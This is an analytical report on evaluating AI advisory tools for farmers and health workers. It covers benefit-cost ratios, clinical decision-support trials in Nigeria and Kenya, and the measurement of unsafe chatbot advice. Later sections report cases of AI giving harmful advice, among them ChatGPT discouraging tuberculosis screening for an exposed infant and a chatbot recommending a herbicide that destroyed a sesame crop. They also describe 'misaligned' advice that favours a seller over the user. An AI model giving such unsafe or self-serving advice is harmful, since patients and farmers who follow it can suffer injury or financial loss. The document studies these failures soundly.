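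PxD's summary of the trial gives a range of 6 to 18 for 2021, which reflects different ways of calculating profit. Readers can easily mistake a published range like this, or one such as 12:1 to 19:1, for a confidence interval. Farmers sold only about 35% of their rice, and their families probably ate much of the rest. Valuing the unsold rice at the shop price instead of the price farmers received roughly triples the ratio, from 6.2 to 18.6. The shop price makes sense for a family that would otherwise have bought rice, but not for one that would have sold the surplus.

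Cole and colleagues also estimate a long-run benefit-cost ratio of between about 9 and 15. They count only the gain in areas with excess rain in 2021 and assume no benefit elsewhere. They also assume that 6% of farmers face such rain in a typical year, compared with 21% in 2021, and that the service reaches 5.45 million farmers for about $1 million. The least noisy measure of profit gives a ratio of 10.4, with an interval of 3.3 to 17.5.

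This interval looks far more convincing, but it does not adjust for the several outcomes and kinds of weather the researchers examined before choosing this combination. With that adjustment, the gain in profit after heavy rain has a p-value of 0.20 on the least noisy measure and 0.53 on the main one. The calculation also assumes that millions of later users benefit as much as the trial's farmers, all of whom had said they were interested in phone advice. PxD argues that the true ratio is probably higher because the calculation leaves out other crops, dry years and neighbours who hear the advice second-hand.

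It can be reasonable to fund a cheap service without waiting for proof that it raises profits. Ama Krushi cost about 71 cents per farmer in 2021, so an average gain of 0.7% in rice profit would have paid for it. By the formula above, a trial would need about 1.5 million farmers per group to detect a gain that small. Cole and Fernando cite the argument that governments might accept such uncertainty unless they are very averse to risk.

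Farmers may risk more money by following the advice than the service costs to run. In Gujarat, they spent an extra $30 on inputs, three times the yearly cost of the service. If the inputs did not pay off, the farmers bore the loss. A ratio based on measured profit accounts for that spending, even if imprecisely.

Some ratios do not use measured profit. Precision Agriculture for Development (2020), as PxD was then called, estimated a ratio of about 9:1 for text messages about lime. It combined the increase in lime use with maize yields from separate field trials, and acknowledged in its slides that this required "many assumptions". Fabregas and colleagues estimated returns in a similar way. This method is useful when the practice is well tested on similar soils, but it cannot detect when adoption brings no benefit, because it assumes that there is one.

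The charity evaluator GiveWell (2022) estimated that PxD as a whole was somewhat less cost-effective than GiveWell's top charities. That is a demanding standard, and a service can fall short of it and still be worth funding.

Counts of successful trials need the same scrutiny as ratios. PxD states in its annual report that 13 of 15 trials comparing its advice with no digital advice found clear positive effects on "farmer knowledge, practice adoption, or productivity", so a trial could be counted for improving knowledge alone. Some programmes have achieved more. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized trials, reports that video training in a rice-growing technique raised yields and estimated profits among women farmers in Bihar. A ministry choosing between services should ask how many of the 13 trials measured profit, and what those trials found.

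## Clinical decisions, records and patients' health

A health worker who consults an AI leaves a written record of what she found and decided. Researchers can ask doctors to grade those records, which is much quicker than waiting to see which patients recover. But a record can improve while the patient's health stays the same. The worker may only be writing down more of what she already did, or she may be correcting a mistake that would have done no harm.

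Two studies used evidence from outside the clinical record. In Nigeria, physicians examined the same patients as the health workers, and laboratory tests showed who had certain illnesses. In Kenya, researchers phoned thousands of patients to ask what happened to them after the visit.

### One patient, two plans

Abaluck and colleagues ran the Nigerian study at two private clinics in the city of Kano from January to May 2025. It covered 660 patients and 21 community health extension workers. Each visit went as follows:

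1. A health worker questioned and examined the patient, then wrote a plan with a diagnosis, any tests to order and the treatment to give depending on the results.
2. A language model read the plan and sent back advice, and the worker could revise the plan. The model was OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the study's registry entry by Abaluck (2025), *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*
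3. A physician saw the patient afresh, made a separate plan and provided the treatment. Neither of the worker's plans affected the patient's care.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients who had relevant symptoms and whom the physician had not already tested. They offered the urine test only to women and girls, and the anaemia test only to adults.
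5. That evening or the next day, the physician looked at all the test results and rated the worker's two plans. The plans came in random order, with no label to show which one followed the AI's advice.

Three academic doctors later rated both plans for 59 of the patients. They worked from the health worker's notes, the physician's notes and the test results, without meeting the patients.

The same worker planned the same patient's care twice, so differences in how sick the patients were cannot explain differences between the two plans. No worker revised a plan without advice, so any improvement from simply taking a second look is counted as an effect of the AI. This bias would make the AI look more helpful than it was, so it cannot explain a lack of improvement. The main limitation is that nobody received the care in either plan, so the study can measure only decisions, not health.

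Because of a software error, physicians always saw the unassisted plan first until late February, and they tended to judge whichever plan they read first more harshly. The researchers discarded those early ratings, which left 491 patients, and their main tables cover 450 of them. They kept all 660 patients for comparisons that did not depend on a physician's opinion.

### Physicians, academics and laboratory tests

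After reading the AI's advice, the workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%, but the physicians saw little improvement. The intervals in this table are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Physician's judgement of the plan | Without AI | Change with AI, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a treatment error | 64.2% | −0.9 (−4.0 to 2.2) |
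| Lacks a diagnosis | 42.6% | 0.0 (−1.8 to 1.8) |
| Lacks a medicine | 38.3% | −2.5 (−4.9 to −0.1) |
| Could cause short-term harm | 52.4% | −1.8 (−5.1 to 1.5) |
| Raises the risk of lasting harm | 8.6% | −0.9 (−1.9 to 0.1) |

Slightly fewer plans left out a needed medicine, but the number of tests that physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. None of the four main outcomes the researchers had named in advance improved significantly. Almost two-thirds of the unassisted plans contained an error, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

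The academic doctors rated the AI's advice more favourably than the physicians did. For the same 59 patients, the academics found an error in about 63% of plans made without the advice and 48% of plans made with it, while the physicians found one in 93% and 90%. The academics judged the assisted plan less harmful in about 38% of cases and the unassisted plan in 13%. The physicians judged the unassisted plan less harmful slightly more often than the assisted one.

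This contrast is the study's best-known result, but it comes from only 59 patients. The researchers picked them because the physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. With so few patients, the physicians' ratings are compatible with a fall in errors of up to 13 points. Abaluck and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge the harm in the plans for the larger group, and it found no clear improvement either. So it would be wrong to conclude that anyone who judges a plan on paper will prefer the assisted one.

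Much of the disagreement seems to have been about high blood pressure. In one example printed in the paper, a patient had joint pain and a blood pressure of 163/107, and the worker planned to give naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. The AI told the worker to measure again and to treat the blood pressure first. The academics expected larger health gains from advice like this than the physicians did. The academics may have been right, since they had more training and untreated high blood pressure does its damage over years. The physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that the patients would keep taking the tablets. The study cannot show which group judged better.

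Laboratory tests do not depend on anyone's judgement in this way. The next table shows how many of the patients with an abnormal result would have been sent for the test under each plan.

| Condition | Patients with an abnormal result | Worker without AI | Worker with AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

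The AI's advice led workers to order fewer malaria tests, which was sensible because the study took place in the dry season and they were testing over half of all patients. It also led them to order 27 more anaemia tests, which found one more case. Screening found anaemia in 11% of the patients it covered, so the advice was worse at choosing whom to test than random selection from those patients would have been. One malaria case went undetected after the advice because of a worker's mistake. The AI had advised confirming a positive test before treating, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

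Treatment for the three conditions did not improve either. Among the cases the researchers could check, treatment was wrong in 7.4% without AI and about 7.0% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The last column of the table shows a problem with using physicians as the standard. They would have tested only four of the 49 patients with anaemia, no more than the workers without AI. Abaluck and colleagues also measured how closely the workers' plans matched the physicians' own, and found almost no change with AI. This is limited evidence of whether AI improved the plans, because moving closer to the physician's plan would not always have been an improvement. The physicians' ratings are better evidence because the physicians gave them after seeing the test results.

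### What a written record leaves out

Someone reading a record can check whether the diagnosis fits the symptoms and the treatment fits the diagnosis, but not whether the worker asked the right questions. Suppose a woman complains of tiredness, and the worker records poor sleep, diagnoses stress and recommends rest. The record makes sense, but if the worker never asked about heavy periods, nothing in it suggests anaemia.

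An AI that reads the same record lacks the same information. It may suggest adding warning signs and a follow-up date, and a reviewer would then rate the plan higher, although the woman's anaemia is still untreated. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that safe care depends on deciding what to ask and when to stop.

Records can also make care look worse than it was. A clinician may listen to a child's chest, hear nothing unusual and not write down that she listened. If an AI then prompts her to record more, her care will appear to reviewers to have improved, even if she examines children just as well as she did before.

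Both problems affect the study by Korom and colleagues at the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, where independent physicians graded records from visits with and without AI Consult. The physicians found 32% fewer errors in history-taking and examination with the AI, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The largest improvement was in history-taking and examination, where it is hardest to tell from a record whether the clinician asked better questions or kept better notes. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters long with the AI and 490 without. Some of the improvement was probably real, since a red alert about a missing temperature can prompt the clinician to take it. But grading by GPT-4.1 showed a 22% fall in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' grading. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be because a similar model had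 already influenced what the clinicians wrote.

Abaluck and colleagues tested how much the missing information mattered. They kept each worker's plan but replaced the worker's account of the symptoms and examination with the physician's, then asked the AI for advice again. Its suggestions about laboratory tests moved somewhat closer to the physician's choices, but its suggestions about medicines did not clearly change. It still made an average of more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. Poor questioning therefore explains only part of the disappointing result, although the physicians' notes may also have been incomplete.

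### A trial that followed patients

Penda's AI was evaluated twice before anyone ran a trial designed around patients' recovery. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. Because the study looked back at visits and did not assign the AI at random, it could assess the system's output but not its effect on care. Korom and colleagues then gave the AI to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

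In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the trial designed around recovery, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which then ran on GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. They lost touch with fewer than 1% of patients, a much smaller share than in the earlier study.

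A panel of Kenyan family physicians graded 2,000 of the records. With the AI, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as high for diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for completeness, and all three intervals were well above 1. The panel also rated most of the red alerts it reviewed as safe and appropriate. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups.

The researchers also counted specific decisions, and those did not improve.

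| Decision | Without AI | With AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly diagnosed high blood pressure in an adult | 5.5% | 4.7% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Started treatment after that diagnosis | 23.5% | 17.4% | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| Used or withheld antibiotics correctly in a patient with fever | 46% | 42% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Diagnosed malnutrition in a young child assessed for it | 36% | 38% | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |

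Most of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed real gains. Even so, it is odd that reviewers rated treatment plans so much better when none of these decisions clearly improved. The clinics' software let clinicians copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the reviewers may partly have been grading the AI's writing. They did not know which records came from the AI group, but they could still have preferred the AI's wording.

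After adjustment, antibiotics cost about 15 cents less per patient with the AI, while running the model cost 4 cents. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the 4 cents does not include installing the system or training staff.

### More failures, but a lower odds ratio

The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Those figures give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly unfavourable to the AI. However, the trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the AI.

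Both figures can be correct, because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as sicker patients, the overall rates will reflect which clinics patients attended as well as how clinicians treated them.

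An invented example with two clinics shows how the direction can reverse.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 30 failures in 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 in 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 3 in 400 (0.75%) | 10 in 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 in 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 in 1,400 (1.9%) |

Patients do better with the AI at each clinic, with an odds ratio for failure of about 0.75. They seem to do worse with the AI overall because most patients treated with it attended the clinic where failure was common.

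The trial's statistical model compares patients mainly within clinics and accounts for differences between clinicians, so that one clinician with many patients and many failures does not dominate the result. This is the better analysis for a trial like this one, but because the result changed direction after adjustment, it depends more heavily on the model than it otherwise would. Assigning the AI to half the clinicians within each clinic, as the earlier study did, would probably have produced more similar groups.

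Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimate favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. A single clinic had too few failures to be informative alone, so their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. When that average favours the AI, most of the clinic estimates will too, so the count of 14 is weaker support than it appears.

The interval from 0.55 to 1.08 means that the AI might have cut the odds of treatment failure by as much as 45% or raised them by as much as 8%. If 2.0% of patients would have had a treatment failure without the AI, the rate with it could be anywhere from about 1.1% to 2.2%. The researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. A very large benefit and a substantial increase in failures are therefore both unlikely, but the results are consistent with either a useful benefit or none.

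### Treatment failure as an outcome

A patient counted as a treatment failure if she came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or had a safety problem. Safety problems ranged from an inappropriate prescription or a missed diagnosis to death. Two physicians from the panel reviewed each reported event without knowing which group the clinician was in, and a third decided if they disagreed.

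*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the problem that this definition tries to solve. The quality of a note, for example, is easy to link to the AI but may matter little to patients. Death matters greatly, but it has many other causes. It is also rare in primary care. Only 31 patients in the Kenyan trial died or went to hospital, 17 without the AI and 14 with it. Treatment failure gave the researchers 196 events to compare, and it applies to almost any illness.

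The drawback is that very different events count equally. A second visit for a lingering cough counts as much as a death, so an AI that prevented deaths but led to a few more return visits would look like a failure.

Some return visits are also a sign of good care. A clinician who tells a mother to bring her child back if the fever lasts three days has given sound advice, but if the mother returns, the visit may count as a failure. PATH (2025), the health nonprofit that sponsored the trial, hoped the AI would spare patients unnecessary repeat visits. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the AI were less likely to leave out patient education and follow-up plans, so the AI may have prompted more visits like the mother's.

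Patients who receive poor care may also be less likely to seek further care elsewhere. In the same study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for further care, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged the visit by whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. An AI that prevented needless antibiotic prescriptions could therefore lead more patients to go to another clinic.

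A 14-day follow-up is too short to reveal some mistakes. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Nairobi clinician who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. An alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a sound that can indicate a heart defect, referred him to a specialist and later said she would otherwise have sent him home. If she had, and his cold had cleared up within two weeks, the visit would probably have counted as a success. One case cannot show how often this happens, but when it does, an outcome measured at 14 days would miss most of the alert's benefit.

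An assistant that covers only one disease is easier to evaluate. For example, *Integrating clinical decision support and mobile health for differentiated HIV service delivery* (2026) reports a trial of digital support at rural clinics in Lesotho. The trial could focus on how well patients' HIV treatment was working, but no comparable measure exists for all patients at a general clinic.

### How many patients a trial needs

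Each group needs about 16 × (variation ÷ effect)² patients, the same formula as for farm trials. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variation is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of patients who have the outcome.

Suppose the AI lowers treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%:

1. The average of the two rates is 1.75%, which gives a variation of about 13.1 percentage points.
2. The effect is 0.5 points, so variation ÷ effect is about 26.2, and its square is just under 690.
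3. Multiplying by 16 gives about 11,000 patients per group.

Patients of the same clinician resemble each other, and Agweyu and colleagues assumed that this would raise the number of patients needed by half. That makes about 16,500 per group, or 33,000 in all. Their trial analysed 9,347 patients, so it had only about one chance in three of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. The trial's best estimate, an odds ratio of 0.77, implies almost exactly that fall, so the trial was too small to confirm it.

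The researchers had planned for a much larger effect, a halving of treatment failure from 2% to 1%. In hindsight, this was too much to expect. Korom and colleagues found that a nearly identical version of the AI prevented about 13% of treatment errors and 16% of diagnostic errors. Even if every treatment failure results from an error, the AI should not prevent a much larger share of failures than this unless it is particularly good at catching dangerous errors. Detecting a fall of an eighth, from 2.0% to 1.75%, would take about 47,000 patients per group, or roughly 140,000 in all after allowing for clustering. The researchers similarly concluded that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospitalisation and death could take more than 100,000 patients.

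### No benefit, or one that is hard to see

The AI may have improved records without improving patients' health, or any health benefit may have been too small or too slow for the trial to detect.

A small benefit is plausible. One of the trial's researchers points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that most patients at a general clinic recover whatever the clinician does. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the AI, yet only about 4% of the patients reached by phone did not feel better after eight days. Most of those errors evidently had little effect on how patients felt a week later, so preventing some of them would not help many people in that time.

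The trial may also have understated the AI's effect. The earlier rollout took place at nearly all the same clinics and ended four days before the trial began, so many clinicians in the comparison group had probably just spent 11 weeks using the AI. Clinicians in that rollout had learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. Treatment errors had fallen only slightly, by an amount that was not statistically significant, until Penda coached clinicians to respond to alerts. The trial added no incentives to use the AI.

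The case for a large delayed benefit is weaker, and the trial showed little sign of one. Such a benefit would have to come largely from long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, which do their damage over years. But clinicians with the AI were no more likely to diagnose or start treating high blood pressure, and they tested about the same share of at-risk patients for diabetes (5.1%, compared with 5.8% without the AI). The AI may still help the occasional patient with a serious hidden problem, like the boy in Nairobi.

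A reduction of about an eighth in treatment failures therefore seems plausible but unproven. At 400,000 visits a year, roughly Penda's volume, it would mean about 1,000 fewer failures, which would be worth 4 cents a visit. But zero effect is also well within the interval, and better records are not enough to rule it out.

Another trial could reduce the uncertainty by enrolling patients who are more likely to do badly. If 10% of them had a treatment failure without the AI, detecting a one-quarter reduction in failures would take about 2,000 patients per group before adjusting for clustering, instead of 11,000. Penda already audits its clinicians' work, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with fewer resources might gain more from the AI. The Nigerian study gives some reason for caution, because the health workers there made many errors and the AI's advice did little to reduce them.

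## Harmful and misaligned advice

The main worry from the trials so far is that advice achieves too little. Advice can also leave people worse off, and an answer can be bad even if every statement in it is true.

Mistaken advice gets a fact wrong. Many mistakes are harmless. For example, a chatbot might tell a farmer that her beans will mature in 80 days when they take 75, or tell a pregnant woman that her baby is the size of a lemon when it is closer to a lime.

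Advice is unsafe if following it would probably cause harm. A chatbot might recommend a weedkiller that also kills the crop. Or it might tell a woman who is eight months pregnant and has a severe headache and blurred vision to lie down until morning. Her symptoms can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, so the reply would be unsafe even if everything else in it were true. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* that unsafe outcomes often come from choosing the wrong kind of response, such as explaining headaches to a woman who needs to go to hospital.

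Misaligned advice serves a goal other than the user's, even when it is factually correct. A fertilizer app may recommend the dose that produces the largest harvest when the farmer would earn more by using less. A pharmacy's chatbot may recommend the shop's own brand of paracetamol when the patient could buy the same drug next door for a quarter of the price. An agronomist or doctor who checked these answers only for accuracy would find no errors.

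The categories overlap, since advice to use the wrong dose can be mistaken, unsafe and good for the seller. Unsafe advice is also distinct from harm, because it causes harm only if someone follows it.

### Real conversations with ChatGPT

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses real conversations, whereas most safety tests use invented patients. The researchers recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through a crowdsourcing site and paid them to donate their complete chat histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health.

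An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored ChatGPT's replies from 1 (most dangerous) to 7, based on how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the reply included safeguards such as a warning. Each conversation took the score of its worst reply, and a score of 3 or below counted as high-risk. In Nigeria, 20.6% of health conversations were high-risk, compared with 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan. The median score was 6 in every country, but more than half of the users who had asked about health had at least one high-risk conversation.

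The risk depended heavily on the question.

| Type of question | High-risk conversations, range across the four countries |
|---|---|
| Managing a known condition | 40–48% |
| Symptoms | 33–40% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 23–34% |
| General health information | 8–12% |

Age and sex made little difference, except in Nigeria, where 27.7% of women's conversations were high-risk, compared with 10.0% of men's. Nigerian women also asked on behalf of a child or other dependant much more often than men did, which may partly explain the difference.

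One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found that ChatGPT had given wrong or harmful advice in 61 of them. In 56, it had failed to send the user to a professional or had played down the urgency. In one case, it advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also cite a 2024 study with simulated patients in which ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful medicines in 23 of 27 trials, including 16 in which it had diagnosed the illness correctly.

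Some answers are dangerous only because of the user's circumstances. Fasting, for example, is a small risk for most healthy adults but a serious one for somebody with an ulcer. The judge rescored the replies in 5,657 conversations after reading what the user had revealed in earlier chats, and about a quarter of the conversations it had first rated low-risk became high-risk. Ratings for fitness advice changed most, with the share of conversations rated high-risk rising from 28–38% to 55–68%. Users aged 36 and over were about one and a half times as likely as those under 26 to have a conversation reclassified as high-risk, probably because they had disclosed more illnesses and medicines.

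ChatGPT could in principle have used that history to add a warning. This would be harder for a village phone service, because several people may share one phone and the history may be someone else's.

The high-risk share also rose with each main version of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, but individual replies did not necessarily get worse. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella list longer conversations among the possible explanations. A longer conversation has more chances to include a high-risk reply. If 2% of replies were high-risk, independently of each other, a conversation with three replies would have about a 6% chance of including one, and a conversation with 12 replies about a 22% chance.

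No panel of doctors scored these conversations. The researcher who read the 128 found a concrete fault in every one, which is reassuring about the scores, but a doctor who did not know the scores might have been more forgiving. The participants were online workers who could type, and most were young, so the rates may be quite different for callers in a low-literacy setting.

### Why unsafe-answer rates cannot be ranked

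Two other studies found much lower rates. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Sharma, Khadka and colleagues, 2026), about 9,000 people in Nepal asked GPT-3.5 questions in late 2023 and early 2024, and reproductive health experts labelled the replies to some 14,000 questions. The paper reports 98 unsafe replies, or 0.74%, in its results but gives 0.32% in its discussion, without explaining the difference. The higher figure is better to use because it comes with a count.

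Both figures are low partly because the experts called a reply unsafe only if it failed to deal properly with life-threatening violence, abuse or mental-health problems. They counted a wrong fact about contraception as an inaccuracy instead, and they marked 13.8% of replies as inaccurate. People asked their questions in group workshops, where a neighbour might see the screen, and they raised sexual violence less than any other topic. A length limit also cut off 65% of replies mid-sentence. A reply that stops before its warning could be dangerous, but the experts might have labelled it only as incomplete.

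The third rate comes from the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues asked a panel to review 1,000 AI outputs behind red alerts, which appear when the AI judges that the clinician's notes contain a serious error. The panel rated 31 outputs somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 unsafe and inappropriate, or 4.2% together. Given sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 6%. Some of the 31 may have been inappropriate but not dangerous, such as a suggestion to order an unnecessary test. The sample also excludes any cases in which the AI showed green for a dangerous plan.

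| Study | What the rate is a share of | Who judged | Unsafe or high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Whole health conversations, scored by their worst reply | An AI model | 20.6–26.3% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Single replies to questions asked in workshops | Reproductive-health experts | 0.74% (or 0.32%) |
| Agweyu and colleagues | AI outputs behind red alerts | A clinical panel | 4.2% |

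The last column is not a reliable way to rank the systems by safety. Such a ranking would place GPT-3.5 in Nepal first, even though it was the oldest of the three models and gave fully accurate answers only 62% of the time. A fair comparison would put the same questions to every system and have the same judges apply one definition to single replies.

Even for one system, the failure rate can look very different depending on the denominator. Jha and colleagues built a filter that looks for emergencies before their maternal-health chatbot writes a reply. On 150 test questions, it caught 86.7% of the emergencies and missed 13.3%. If one real question in 100 were an emergency, the same miss rate would mean that missed emergencies made up only 0.13% of all questions. Both figures would be correct, but a developer will be tempted to publish the smaller one. The chatbot can still catch an emergency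 when it writes the reply, so the full system may miss fewer emergencies than the filter alone.

### What a clean sample can establish

Suppose a farm chatbot answers a million questions a month. An agronomist reads 1,000 answers picked at random and finds none unsafe. The true rate could still be surprisingly high:

1. If a share p of all answers is unsafe, the chance that one random answer is safe is 1 − p.
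2. The chance that all 1,000 are safe is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.
3. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. At any higher rate, the agronomist would very probably have found at least one unsafe answer.

The sample with no unsafe answers is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 unsafe answers a month. When a check finds no unsafe answers, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of answers checked. Showing that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is unsafe would therefore take 30,000 answers, all of them safe. A doctor's assessment cost Rutunda and colleagues $9.17 in Rwanda. At that price, checking 30,000 answers would cost about $275,000, and the developer might replace the model before the work was finished.

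The same rule applies to reassuring trial results. Reviewers in the Kenyan trial attributed no serious adverse events to the AI, and the paper concludes that the assistance was safe. With 4,693 patients in the AI group, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm from the AI is about 0.06%. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, up to about 250 patients could suffer such harm without contradicting the trial's result. The trial makes frequent serious harm unlikely, but it was too small to rule out rare harm, and it relied on reviewers recognising the AI's part in a bad outcome.

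An evaluator can find more unsafe answers by looking where they are likely to be. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's million answers are unsafe, and 800 of those are among 50,000 answers about pesticides. Suppose also that an AI screen checks all the answers and flags 90% of the unsafe ones and 2% of the safe ones. It would flag about 20,900 answers, 900 of them unsafe.

| Which 1,000 answers the agronomist reads | Unsafe answers she should expect |
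|---|---|
| A random sample of all answers | 1 |
| A random sample of answers about pesticides | 16 |
| A random sample of answers the AI flagged | 43 |

Random sampling finds the fewest problems, but it is the only one of these methods that directly estimates the overall rate of unsafe answers. The estimate is unreliable when unsafe answers are this rare, because the agronomist has a 37% chance of finding none.

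An evaluator who samples only pesticide questions will find far more harmful answers. But reporting their 1.6% rate as the rate for the whole service would overstate it by a factor of 16, so she has to weight each topic's rate by its share of all questions. She also has to know which topics are risky. In the ChatGPT study, the fitness conversations were rated fairly safe when the judge had no information about the users, and less safe when it did.

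The AI screen is cheap and checks every answer, but the 100 unsafe answers it misses are scattered among 979,000 others, so checking another 1,000 of those would probably find none. A better way to measure what it misses is to add answers that experts already know are unsafe and count how many it catches. Screens can also miss the same kinds of errors as the model they check. Jha and colleagues found that AI judges' scores were comparable to experts' scores, but that the experts' comments revealed systematic differences.

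Expert review has limits too. In the Nepali study, four experts labelled all the replies on 11 criteria and had too much work to routinely check each other's labels. An agronomist reading a log also has only the farmer's description of the field to go on.

Follow-up calls can reveal what happened after the advice. It makes more sense to call people whose answers an expert has already judged unsafe than to call users at random, because 1,000 random calls would reach about one person who had received an unsafe answer, and that person may have ignored it. The call should come at once and correct the advice, even though the correction makes it impossible to learn what the original answer would have done.

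### A ruined sesame crop

TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI*, published in August 2026, retells a local press story from Chuzhou, China. A 67-year-old farmer called Wu asked a chatbot about weeds and pests in his sesame, and it recommended a mixture of chemicals. He sprayed the whole field, and the seedlings on almost 25 acres died overnight. One of the chemicals kills broadleaf weeds, and sesame is a broadleaf plant.

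If the account is right, this one case is enough to show that a chatbot can give a farmer ruinous advice and that he may follow it despite an on-screen notice telling him to verify it. Other developers can check for the same problem by asking their own chatbots about weeds in sesame and searching their logs for growers who received a similar answer.

The report cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many farmers asked a similar question and got a good answer. It also leaves unclear how much of the loss was the chatbot's fault. TechRadar notes that the weedkiller needed targeted spraying, but not whether the chatbot mentioned this. Nobody could repeat the test from the article, because it does not name the chatbot and the chemical names it prints appear to be garbled translations. It is also unclear what Wu would have done without the chatbot. A pesticide dealer can recommend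 the wrong chemical too, though a total loss overnight is much worse than most farmers would expect from an ordinary season's weeds.

Incident reports are more likely to capture harm that is sudden and visible. A farmer who wastes a little money on fertilizer every season because of bad advice will not be in the news, and may never find out. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that regulators require drugs to be monitored after approval, but nothing similar exists for AI health advice. A useful incident record would include the exact question and reply, the model version, what the user did and what happened next. People in low-literacy settings would need a way to report problems by voice, preferably to a person.

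### The largest harvest or the largest profit

Agronomists often judge advice by yield, while a farmer may care more about what she has left after paying for inputs. Suppose that nitrogen fertilizer raises the harvest on her field as follows, where N is the amount of nitrogen in kilos per hectare:

extra maize (kg per hectare) = 20N − 0.1N²

The first kilo of nitrogen adds almost 20 kilos of maize, and each further kilo adds less. Nitrogen costs $1.50 a kilo and maize sells for $0.20.

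1. At any dose, one more kilo of nitrogen adds about 20 − 0.2N kilos of maize. This reaches zero at 100 kilos, which is therefore the dose with the largest harvest. It adds 1,000 kilos of maize worth $200 and costs $150, so the farmer gains $50.
2. A kilo of nitrogen pays for itself only if it adds at least 7.5 kilos of maize, which are worth $1.50. Setting 20 − 0.2N equal to 7.5 gives a dose of 62.5 kilos.
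3. That dose adds 859 kilos of maize worth $172 and costs $94, so she gains about $78.

When a farmer applies 100 kilos of nitrogen per hectare, the last 37.5 kilos cost her $56 and bring in $28. An adviser that recommends 100 kilos is right that the extra nitrogen increases the harvest, but she loses $28 per hectare by following the advice.

The price of maize at harvest is uncertain when she buys the fertilizer, which makes the large dose riskier as well.

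| Nitrogen per hectare | Cost | Gain if maize sells at $0.12 | Gain at $0.20 | Gain at $0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kg | $45 | $16 | $57 | $108 |
| 62.5 kg | $94 | $9 | $78 | $164 |
| 100 kg | $150 | −$30 | $50 | $150 |

At the middle price, a farmer who can afford only 30 kilos does better than a neighbour who borrows $150 for the full dose, even before counting interest.

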